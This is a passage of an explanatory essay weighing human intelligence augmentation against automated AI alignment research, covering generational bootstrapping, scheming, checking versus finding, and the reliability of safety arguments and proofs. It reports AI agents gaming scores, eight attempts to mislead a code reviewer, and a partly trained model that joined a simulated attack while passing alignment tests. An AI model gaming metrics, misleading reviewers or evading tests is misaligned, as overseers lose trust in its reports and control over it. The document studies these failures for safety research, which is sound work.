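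That reply would make the third row much less dangerous, since the table only describes teams that go ahead. But recognising the danger doesn't seem to depend on intelligence alone. Dai recognised it without augmentation, while many very clever AI researchers disagreed with him. The reply therefore works only if augmented people are good at judging their own solutions as well as inventing them. Later versions of the argument depend mostly on this ability to judge.

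### Nobody promised a fair challenge

Yudkowsky and Soares write in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that humans are nowhere close to solving alignment, and that nothing guarantees people "fair" challenges. A problem can be too hard for the best living scientists to solve at all, or to solve before the deadline. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page of the supplement, describes alignment as probably solvable in principle but far beyond what today's researchers could get right on the first critical try.

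Yudkowsky made this point long ago. In the 2008 chapter, he asked how a tenth-century peasant was supposed to invent a cure for tuberculosis. The disease killed people whether or not they had any chance of curing it. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that he had finally understood he was "not being graded on a curve". He had been comparing his project with rival projects, but the best team in the world can still fail, because *F* is a pass mark that doesn't depend on how other teams do.

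The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about a great deal, accepts this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to *AGI Ruin*, he adds a reason to expect alignment to be harder than most research. Scientists usually pick problems that look tractable or just out of reach, but people took up alignment because it was important, without first checking that it was tractable. Science's past successes are therefore a biased sample, and someone who uses them to predict success at alignment will be too optimistic.

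So far, this shows only that the problem might be beyond unaided humans, and the same could be said of any unsolved problem. In the chapter that contains the peasant, Yudkowsky also warned against Lord Kelvin's mistake of treating his own ignorance as a limit on science.

The peasant is also a strange example for an advocate of augmentation to use. He lacked microscopes, chemistry and germ theory. A tenth-century von Neumann would have lacked them too, and would also have died of tuberculosis. The doctors who cured the disease in the twentieth century had brains much like the peasant's, but they also had a thousand years of accumulated knowledge. The story does show that people can face a problem they can't solve in time. But if alignment is like that, a very long halt would be enough to solve it without making anyone smarter.

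One possible reason to think people need more ability, and not just more time, is the lack of progress so far. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many AI researchers would like AI systems to do their "alignment homework" for them, which suggests that the researchers don't feel up to it themselves. How strongly the lack of progress supports this conclusion depends on how hard people have tried. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 50% chance that humans can't solve the problem in the time available. If the work so far would have had a 30% chance of producing a clear breakthrough on a problem they could solve in that time, the absence of one should raise your estimate to only about 59%. If the work would have had a 90% chance, your estimate should rise to about 91%. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that hardly anyone was working on Friendly AI, so 30% is probably closer to the truth for most of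 the field's history.

Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), expects extra intelligence to help careful AI builders more than careless ones, because good outcomes usually take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deep, and what to do afterwards. The difference grows when there is only one chance. Someone who doesn't care about safety can keep trying until they build a powerful AI, but someone who needs the first powerful AI to be safe has to rely on foresight.

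This explains why ability might matter more for alignment than for tuberculosis. Extra centuries help most when people can spend them testing things. But the argument isn't decisive, because researchers can run many tests short of the critical try. Christiano and other critics accuse Yudkowsky of blurring this point. If experiments on weaker systems teach researchers a lot, *F* falls as the experiments accumulate, perhaps far enough for ordinary people to reach it. But *F* mostly stays where it is if strong systems behave in ways the weak ones never did.

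Tsvibt also argues that humanity is short of ideas. Nobody knows how to make a powerful AI safe, how to stop AI progress permanently, or how to convince nearly everyone to leave AI alone for a hundred years. This is true, but a shortage of ideas can have several causes. Another of his examples is curing cancer, where progress surely depends on money and slow clinical trials as well as on how clever the researchers are.

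Together, these reasons make it plausible that alignment is too hard for unaided humans to solve before somebody launches an unsafe AI. They do little to show that it would still be too hard if people had a century or two and no competition. Advocates of augmentation therefore need a reason to doubt that such a long wait is possible. *New cause area*, a recent appeal for work on augmentation, treats a pause on AI as the top priority but adds that "in the long run, you still need an out".

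### Alchemists and Einstein

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also say they think humans are not yet at the level where believing they have a solution to alignment is a strong sign that they have one. This claim doesn't depend on how hard alignment is to solve.

Their example is alchemy. Medieval alchemists tried to turn lead into gold, and many sincerely believed they had found the secret or were close to it. Physicists can now make gold from lead, though only in tiny amounts. (The supplement describes this as knocking neutrons off lead atoms, but that would leave lead. Making gold requires removing three protons.) Being on the verge of a mystical breakthrough ought to feel very different from understanding nuclear physics, but the alchemists couldn't tell the difference and fooled themselves for centuries.

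A hypothetical case shows why this matters even if humans are inventive enough. Suppose 100 teams are each working on a design for Friendly AI. Five have a design that works, and know it. Of the other 95, 19 wrongly believe that theirs works. A confident team then has only a 21% chance of being right. If the teams became no more inventive but judged themselves so much better that only one of the 95 was wrongly convinced, a confident team would be right about 83% of the time. Better judgement alone would change trusting a confident team from a terrible bet to one that might be worth considering.

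*If Anyone Builds It* attributes the alchemists' failure to ordinary human weaknesses. Scientists get attached to their theories and keep them until experiments force them to let go. Some never do, so a field may have to wait for its older members to die. This usually wastes a few careers. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can do better, and they cite Albert Einstein as proof. He worked out general relativity, his theory of gravity, decades before anyone could test it with a clock on a satellite, and he worked from far less evidence than most scientists would have needed. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and correct for dozens of such faults. They might eventually stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when they don't.

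The comparison is encouraging about what human brains can do, but the details are less so. In 1913 Einstein published a version of his theory that was wrong, and he defended it for about two years before finding the right equations in 1915. The earlier version gave less than half the correct figure for a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. If he had been designing an AI, he might have launched the flawed version. Isaac Newton is an even harder case for the supplement, because he was about as able as any scientist in history and still devoted years to alchemy. Two examples can't show that intelligence doesn't help, and Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about people smarter than either man. But the examples do suggest that a genius can still judge their own ideas badly, so augmentation could make people much smarter without improving that judgement very much.

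Yudkowsky's own history is a smaller example. Before late 2002 he had careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, and he recalls even claiming to have allowed for the risk of a fundamental mistake. He later decided that none of this would have saved him, and compared it to arguing that you should step on a piece of ground when you don't know whether there is a mine under it. He had been badly and confidently wrong, which fits the supplement's view of human judgement, but he found the error himself, without augmentation and before building anything, which fits it less well. One of his readers asked how far his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking.

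The supplement also conflates two standards. At one point the augmented researchers succeed whenever they expect to, while at another they still make plenty of mistakes but are no longer systematically overconfident. The second standard is much easier to meet, but meeting it doesn't make a launch safe. A researcher with perfect judgement might correctly conclude that the best available design had a 60% chance of working. That estimate would be very useful, since it might persuade people to wait, but launching the design would still have a 40% chance of ending in disaster.

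### What would the smarter researchers do?

A natural complaint is that advocates never say how augmented people would solve the problem. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, raised it with Yudkowsky. Her *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* had sorted people into "Prosers", who expect AI to improve gradually and fairly predictably, and "Poets", including herself. In the comments, Yudkowsky objected to being called a Poet and to the suggestion that he thought anyone could solve alignment on paper. He believed that people today would fail with theory and would also fail by adjusting weak, safe systems and hoping that the results carried over to dangerous ones, so his message was to "back off and augment".

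Kosoy asked what augmented people would do instead, and whether it would be something other than clever theory or practice on weak systems. Yudkowsky answered that they could solve the problem however they liked, once they had stopped counting on things that sometimes don't work. He said he had guesses of his own, but that "any group that still needs my hints should wait and augment harder".

Several readers found this unhelpful. One of them, Peter, said he knew of no science in which newcomers had to work out the foundations for themselves. Many twentieth-century physicists could never have invented quantum mechanics, he said, but they did good work once someone had explained it to them. He accepted that Yudkowsky might be withholding his guesses because they were dangerous. Another reader, Ben, replied that Yudkowsky had published over a million words on how to approach the problem, so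 a few more guesses would hardly help. A third asked whether anyone had learned how to approach it by reading those million words. Ben said Soares probably had, and mentioned several others who had made progress on particular questions. But he admitted that fewer people had taken up Yudkowsky's research programme than he would have predicted ten years earlier, and suspected this was mainly because the subject is so hard to experiment on.

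Yudkowsky's refusal to give a method is more reasonable than it looks, because if he could describe the solution, nobody would need augmentation to find it. People can also predict that a stronger chess player will win without knowing her moves, because she has a record of beating other players. But augmented researchers would have no such record on at least the most important part of alignment, so people would have to judge them by their work in other areas.

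His answer does suggest a way to start. If the important ability is to stop expecting things to work when they don't, augmented people could predict which of their ideas will succeed, in fields where experiments settle the matter fairly quickly, and others could count how often they were right. A poor score would be a good reason to keep them away from AI. A very good score would be far better evidence than an IQ score, but it would be less conclusive than a poor one, because the test would cover only problems where mistakes are survivable and the truth comes out soon, and the first critical try isn't like that.

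*If Anyone Builds It* also offers a fallback argument that smarter people might reduce the danger even if they never solved alignment. Designing treaties, laws and professional rules is difficult intellectual work, and people who were better at it might keep a halt going for longer. This argument depends less on Dai's thresholds, since someone who can't reach *F* may still be able to write a better treaty.

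One reader of the exchange with Kosoy thought that Yudkowsky had only reinvented OpenAI's plan, which was to leave alignment to future AI researchers, and had made it worse by replacing the AIs with people. This reader argued that machines should be easier to control, because society accepts restrictions on them that it would never accept on people. Another reader answered that the two plans leave different problems unsolved. Augmentation has to make people smarter, which is a problem in biology, but their values are presumably decent already. OpenAI's plan has to give decent aims to AIs that are presumably smart, which is a large part of the alignment problem itself. That difference is real, but its importance depends on how capable an AI would have to be before it could help, and on whether people could check its work.

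## The case for having AI systems do the safety research

Yudkowsky and Dai disagreed about which people should solve alignment. A third option is to give most of the work to AI systems that are roughly as good at research as people. People would have to align those systems first, but systems about as capable as their makers are presumably easier to align than far more capable ones.

Much alignment research is also fairly ordinary technical work. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* describes many alignment tasks as typical of software engineering, such as debugging complicated code and finding good training data. AI companies already want to automate that kind of work to make their systems more capable, so the same tools should help somewhat with safety research.

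OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the idea famous. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a huge scale. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival company. Nobody had properly tested the plan by then, so the team's end is better evidence about OpenAI than about whether the plan would work.

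### Aligning each generation with the last

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues for aiming to build automated researchers even if humans could build a Friendly AI unaided. He uses Leike's term for the goal, an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI labour that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

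His argument is that a Friendly AI would itself be an excellent alignment researcher, so building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building a Friendly AI. It is probably easier, since a weaker system might do. If humans can build a Friendly AI unaided, they can also build an MVP and finish sooner with its help. If they can't, they might still manage to build the MVP, which could help them with the rest. Carlsmith notes that hardly anyone makes the "alignment homework" complaint about work on making AI more capable, which people expect AI systems to take over.

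A project that is no harder than another may still be too hard. Someone who thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in making any highly capable AI care about the right things will expect the two projects to be about equally hard. Carlsmith doubts they are, because he expects superintelligence to bring extra problems.

Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, set out how the process would go before criticising it:

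1. Researchers build Agent 0, which can do practical alignment work such as running experiments. They confirm that it isn't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with humans on methods for aligning Agent 1, which is slightly more capable. Together they estimate the chance that Agent 1 isn't scheming.
3. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy Agent 1 and set copies of it to work on Agent 2.
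4. They do the same for each new generation, and humans hand over more of the research each time.

If the gap between generations stays small, each agent should be able to do the extra research that its successor requires. But smaller gaps mean more handovers. If each handover independently has a 99% chance of going right, the chance that 20 in a row go right is 82%. At 95% each, it is 36%. Later agents may be better at checking, which would improve these odds, but an early mistake would put untrustworthy researchers in charge of every later check.

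Carlsmith accepts risks like these mainly because of speed. Once AI systems do most of the work of making AI more capable, safety research that relies on slow and scarce humans will fall behind unless somebody holds AI development back. He favours holding it back but doubts that the world will do so for long.

### Copies of experts, or better experts?

Carlsmith also considers the possibility that neither ordinary humans nor an alignment MVP can finish the safety research. In that case, he says, people should either never build superintelligence or turn to enhanced human labour. He grants that enhanced people have one big advantage, since they might start out with human-like values.

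He worries that most enhancement would take a long time to develop, and that the enhanced people would still think at biological speed and be unable to copy themselves. Whole brain emulation is the only kind he knows of that avoids the second problem. He suggests using AI to develop it faster, though he expects most versions of this plan would still require holding AI back considerably. If the world could hold AI back indefinitely, he thinks enhanced people might well be preferable to automated researchers. So he and Yudkowsky disagree more about how long a halt could last than about enhancement.

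In a footnote, Carlsmith asks advocates of augmentation why enhanced humans would solve alignment if thousands of tireless researchers at the level of the best humans couldn't. Yudkowsky would answer that enhanced people would be better at telling when their own ideas are wrong. A thousand copies of an expert can do a thousand times as much work, but they all have the same blind spots. If today's experts are like alchemists, an alignment MVP that only matches them will repeat their mistakes faster. Carlsmith acknowledges that an MVP no better than top humans provides only a speed-up. The plan therefore relies on later generations of AI having better judgement than the people who approved the earlier ones.

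### Would a useful system already be dangerous?

One of the two main objections is that a system clever enough to work out how to align a superintelligence may itself be a threat. Its makers would then have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could safely ask for its help. Carlsmith calls a strong version of this view "If science then scheming". On this view, any AI that does serious science at the level of the best humans must plan ahead, understand its own situation and have long-term goals, and by default such an AI will scheme against the people it works for.

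He replies that an AI able to take over would probably also be able to do excellent alignment research, so somebody is likely to have a capable research system for at least a while before humans lose control. But this shows only that AI will be able to help no later than it is able to take over, and the time between the two could be several years or zero.

Carlsmith's better reply is that an AI doing alignment research may not need long-term goals. Alignment research as a whole aims at a distant result, but a system that designs one experiment or studies one part of a neural network can have a goal that ends when the task does. It may not need to know much about the wider world either. Some people would use AI only for narrower science, such as the biology of augmentation, because alignment researchers have to think about human psychology, game theory and computer security. Carlsmith agrees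 that narrower work is safer in this respect, but the usual training on internet text already exposes AI systems to all those subjects.

If the systems turn out to be schemers anyway, developers might detect the scheming and train it away. Failing that, they could lock the schemers down and use only work that humans can check very thoroughly. Carlsmith says this last idea "should scare us" and that people heading towards it should first look for another plan.

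All of this requires good tests for misbehaviour, starting with Agent 0. In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a worrying case from the following year, in which Anthropic's automated alignment tests missed severe misalignment in a partly trained model. The model had a strong tendency to join in a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. This doesn't show that the model was scheming, but it does show that a severely misaligned system can pass the kind of test that would be used to decide whether it should work on its successor.

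### Finding an answer and checking one

The other main objection is that humans who can't solve alignment may not be able to tell whether a machine has, even if the machine isn't trying to deceive them. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people have spent ten years watching him argue with Paul Christiano and still "can't figure out who's right". Both men are human, and Yudkowsky believes both are honest. He expects it to be much harder to judge between aliens who may be lying.

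The usual answer is that checking is often easier than finding. It takes a while to find by hand the two primes that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 and 97 do. An engineer who could never have invented a better battery can still measure how long it lasts.

Carlsmith thinks the answer works for some alignment research but not all of it, and he sorts the research by how people judge it. Sometimes researchers only want to improve a number, such as how often a model lies in a standard test. Much other alignment work resembles normal science, in which people interpret experiments, make predictions and test them. Humans have a good record of judging such work, and experiments on AI models are quicker than most experiments in biology. But people judge what he calls conceptual research mainly by thinking and arguing about it. His examples outside AI are philosophy, forecasting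 the distant future and some political debates, where smart people keep disagreeing for centuries. In alignment, conceptual research includes identifying new threats, planning overall strategy and deciding whether the combined evidence shows that an AI system is safe.

An idea can be difficult without being conceptual in this sense. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge intellectual advance, but other physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. A theory about how a superintelligence will behave once nobody can stop it makes predictions too, but nobody can safely test the most important ones.

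Dai has worried for years that AI systems will become good at science and engineering but remain poor at philosophy, because philosophers have no agreed method to teach them and no established answers to check their work against. Building Friendly AI might require answering philosophical questions, such as what people would value if they were wiser. An AI system with poor philosophical judgement could get the engineering right and still give the machine it builds the wrong aims. Carlsmith is less pessimistic because in 2025 leading AI models already seemed to him better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. He also says analytic philosophers broadly agree about which papers are good, even when they disagree about the answers. Their judgements could help train an AI to write good papers, but wouldn't establish which of two good papers is right.

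A LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* added that developers can ultimately measure their progress in making AI more capable by things like revenue, whereas measuring progress on alignment depends on human judgement, which may be faulty. The commenter concluded that capabilities research might be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

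Carlsmith proposes starting with work that humans can check. Automated researchers would run vast numbers of experiments on how to supervise AI systems, and people would later use the results to automate conceptual research. In one experiment, developers would keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reach the same results, perhaps by having two copies argue opposite sides. In another, someone would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI help enabled readers to spot them. These experiments are good tests of a method of checking because someone already knows the right answer. The method would then have to work on questions that nobody has settled.

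Bowkis and colleagues think that this last step could go badly wrong even if no AI is scheming. Developers train research agents to produce work that human judges approve of, so if the judges have consistent blind spots, the mistakes that humans are least likely to notice will remain. Agents also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it was being tested.

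Combining the evidence is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by the same agent, each suggesting that its successor is safe. As an invented example, say each paper has a 20% chance of missing a real danger. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on a single assumption with a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%, or roughly 500,000 times higher, even though every paper could be otherwise sound. Agents that share the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, and existing methods of breaking a hard judgement into easier ones don't include a way to combine the easier ones when they depend on each other.

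Human research also has all these faults. Nineteenth-century physicists were confident that light travelled through an invisible aether until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Physics could recover because being wrong for decades did no serious harm. On the first critical try with AI, people might discover their mistake only after launching the machine.

### Research with a score to raise

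At Anthropic, Leike helped to test automated researchers on a small model of the problem of supervising something smarter than yourself. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a weak language model as a teacher. It labelled examples, often wrongly, and the researchers wanted a stronger model to learn as much as possible despite the bad labels. If *w* is the teacher's score, *c* is the stronger model's score after training on correct labels and *s* is its score after learning from the teacher, then

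performance gap recovered = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

A result of 0 means that the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the bad labels cost it nothing.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a task about people's preferences between chatbot replies. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The difference is impressive, even though the agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days, and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked.

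The methods did not always work elsewhere. The best one also did well on mathematics and coding problems, but another failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could score well while ignoring the teacher.

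*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) addressed ten faults in how models behave, including deception, flattery of the user's mistaken beliefs, and giving in to "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the results. The agents worked for up to 48 hours, and each method got about half an hour of training. The score combined three to five public tests, and a method got zero if it failed to improve even one of them. The evaluators also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

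The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their best methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the fixes were partial. In two runs on flattery, for instance, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 human researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on the fault in question, and each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues stress. The humans had to submit an idea without trying it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without making the model worse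 at something else, so the agents had little to beat. The result is good evidence that agents can search through methods faster and more cheaply than people can, but much weaker evidence that they have better ideas.

Another result favours the agents more clearly. Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. Both sets of runs did about equally well.

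The same team also tested something close to a single step of the bootstrapping plan. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable by a standard index. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a set of simulated conversations designed to bring out all ten faults. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is encouraging evidence that each generation might be able to align the next. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve the same score that the team reported. Humans had also already identified the ten faults and learned to measure them, so the agents would have had no score to improve if the next model had a new fault.

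Chen and colleagues detected cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly the agents resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their code. None of the reported results came from cheating. However, the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so 2.4% is best read as a minimum.

### Research without one

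Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent had six days to write a paper, with $3,000 for running the model and separate credits for experiments. The human researchers then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for NeurIPS.

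They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data from a model's internal workings and, when those failed, concluded that no such method would work. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for at least 36 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

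The agents were better at criticising their papers than at improving them. None of the fifteen rounds of self-review recommended acceptance, and the reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. This seems to support the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one, though both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected anything. One of the outside reviewing tools had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

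Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result. The result is striking because Claude Opus 4.8 also powered the agents that had beaten 28 researchers' ideas. The set-ups differed in several ways, but the obvious difference is that those agents had a number to improve, while here the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven leading models on 36 long research tasks and similarly concluded that the models were "engineering optimizers" more than fully autonomous researchers.

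Some defenders of automation would accept that division of labour. Wen and colleagues expect humans to spend less time proposing and testing ideas and more time designing good measures for agents to improve. *Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) examined almost exactly that job in a study of how people direct agents that create new tests for AI. Humans still played a pivotal part, especially in coming up with the ideas. The study also tested whether agents could find where another system had cheated, and current agents were not good enough at it. For now, then, people have to set the targets and do much of the checking for cheating.

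This could change as models improve, but capabilities research may benefit more than alignment research. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that developers increasingly train models on problems whose answers a computer can verify, which may make the models better at capabilities research than at alignment research. Chen and colleagues also fear that the harder alignment failures will show up only after an agent has worked for days, so that each experiment takes far longer than half an hour. Carlsmith wanted automated alignment research so that safety could keep pace with capabilities. If capabilities research speeds up more, developers will still have to slow down and wait for the alignment work, as advocates of augmentation also ask.

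## How confident human researchers could justifiably be

Anyone who launches a very powerful AI will presumably have some argument that it is safe, perhaps based on a mathematical proof, years of tests, or research by other AI systems. Somebody then has to decide how far to trust that argument, and experts have trusted safety arguments that turned out to be wrong.

### When the safety argument is wrong

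Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much such mistakes matter when scientists report a tiny risk of catastrophe. A report might put the risk at one in a billion, but that is the risk if the report's reasoning is correct. Let *X* be the catastrophe, and let *A* be the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

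The vertical bar means "given that". The report provides only P(*X* | *A*), the risk given that its argument is sound, and readers have to estimate the rest themselves.

Suppose a team has an argument that its AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The team is 99% sure that the argument is sound, and thinks the risk would be 30% if it weren't. The total risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.3%. That is about 3,000 times the one-in-a-million figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound. Cutting the calculated risk to one in a trillion would barely change the total. To get the total below one in a thousand, the team would have to be about 99.7% sure of its argument.

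That much trust is hard to earn. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Journals don't retract every paper with a serious flaw, so the true error rate is presumably higher.

One of their examples is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States. Some people feared it might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the risk at less than two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is over a million times the physicists' figure for the risk.

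The argument did contain a mistake. It relied on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. The collider had been running for five years by then. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year, so the physicists were apparently right that the machine was safe, even though their argument for it was unsound.

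Most physics experiments don't destroy planets, so a collider with a bad safety argument is probably still safe, but the same might not be true of an AI. If Yudkowsky is right that an AI will be unsafe unless its builders do something difficult and exact, P(*X* | not *A*) might be 95%, and a team that was 99% sure of its argument would face a risk of nearly 1%. Someone who expects AI systems to pick up decent aims from ordinary training might put P(*X* | not *A*) at 5%, making the risk 0.05%. People who agree about how good the safety argument is may therefore still disagree about whether a launch is safe enough, because they expect different things to happen if the argument fails.

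A second argument greatly reduces the risk if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are is one in 10,000, and the team's risk falls from 0.3% to about 0.003%. Ord and colleagues praise a safety report on the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments in this way. The report argued that any black holes from the collider would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, current physics suggests that they couldn't shed their electric charge, and we would already know from cosmic rays that charged ones are harmless. If that was wrong too, dangerous black holes would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

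Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote that report, spoke of a risk below 10<sup>-40</sup>, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument deserves that much trust, and the three layers are better evidence of safety than the number. AI researchers will struggle to build similar layers, because their arguments tend to share assumptions about how AI systems learn. They also have no evidence comparable to the old stars, because nobody has observed superintelligences running harmlessly for billions of years.

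The formula is a much smaller problem for a team that only has to do better than the alternative. In an earlier example, a ban on AI cut the risk of waiting to about 7%. A team that was only 80% sure of its argument, with a 30% risk if the argument was wrong, would face a risk of about 6% from launching. That is about 60 times the one-in-a-thousand limit, but slightly below the risk of waiting. So the possibility of a bad argument makes it very hard to justify claims of tiny risk, but it doesn't show that launching is always the wrong choice.

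The same correction applies to pessimists. Someone who is 90% confident in an argument that catastrophe is 99.9% certain, and who would otherwise put the risk at 30%, should put it at about 93%. Lowering the estimate from 99.9% to 93% would rarely change what anyone does.

These numbers may all be guesses, but when doing nothing also carries risks, people have to use imprecise and disputed expert judgements because they have nothing better. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Expert estimates of the risk from AI are often far from tiny. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance of extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%, according to The News International's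 *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. The newspaper notes that nobody can test such a prediction.

### What a proof can secure

Mathematical proof looks like the best way to make a safety argument more trustworthy. In a 2005 comment, Yudkowsky explained that he wanted proofs because they would keep small risks from building up over a million changes to an AI's code. If the logical system is consistent, a proof with ten thousand steps is as reliable as one with ten, because the steps are not separate sources of failure. If the AI could prove that each change was safe, its millionth change would depend on the same few assumptions as its first.

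Luke Muehlhauser quoted this comment in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), which is mostly about how those assumptions fail. His examples come from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor very large numbers, which mathematicians believe is extremely hard. Soon afterwards, Ron Rivest pointed out that the system was much easier to break if an attacker could trick a user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Rabin's proof was correct, but his definition of security didn't cover that kind of attack.

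Other attacks exploit the difference between a computer and a mathematical description of one. Attackers have sometimes worked out secrets by measuring the electricity a machine uses or the radiation it gives off while it encrypts a message. A proof about the algorithm usually leaves these out. Proofs can also be wrong. In 2007 a group of cryptographers published a digital signature scheme with a four-page proof of its security, but the proof contained an error, and two years later another group easily broke the scheme.

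Computers can now check proofs line by line, which deals with most errors of this last kind, but they can't check whether people chose the right theorem to prove or whether their model of the world left out something important. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern quotes a programmer's warning to beware of bugs in a program that he had "only proved … correct, not tried". Testing a real machine can expose such omissions because the test includes things the tester may not have thought of, such as the electricity supply.

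For Friendly AI, the theorem would have to include a definition of "good for humanity". Muehlhauser thought that specifying friendliness was much harder than specifying security because it involves a lot of philosophy, which humans are notoriously bad at. Even a modest theorem, that a program will never harm anything, is very demanding. A commenter on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* pointed out that you would first have to describe every way the program's actions might hurt the rest of the world. An attack can consist entirely of normal steps that are harmless by themselves.

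In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, published by the British research agency ARIA, Dalrymple (2023) proposes combining proofs with detailed scientific models of the world. He argues that powerful AI systems may exploit situations outside all human experience, so ordinary tests won't be reliable enough to certify them. He expects that people will eventually build models of the physical and social conditions for human flourishing that human auditors can check. If so, a proof about the model would be strong evidence that a system is safe. But the auditors would still have to judge whether the model was complete, because that can't be proved.

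Muehlhauser summed up MIRI's view as saying that a Friendly AI with a proof might work, and one without a proof definitely wouldn't. His examples support the first claim well, but nothing in the post supports the second, which is much stronger. In a footnote, he says MIRI didn't expect to need a proof about an entire AI, and that builders might design only its top layer of control so that they could prove things about it. That is more practical, though the lower layers might then cause harm in ways the proof doesn't cover.

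### Can an AI trust its successor?

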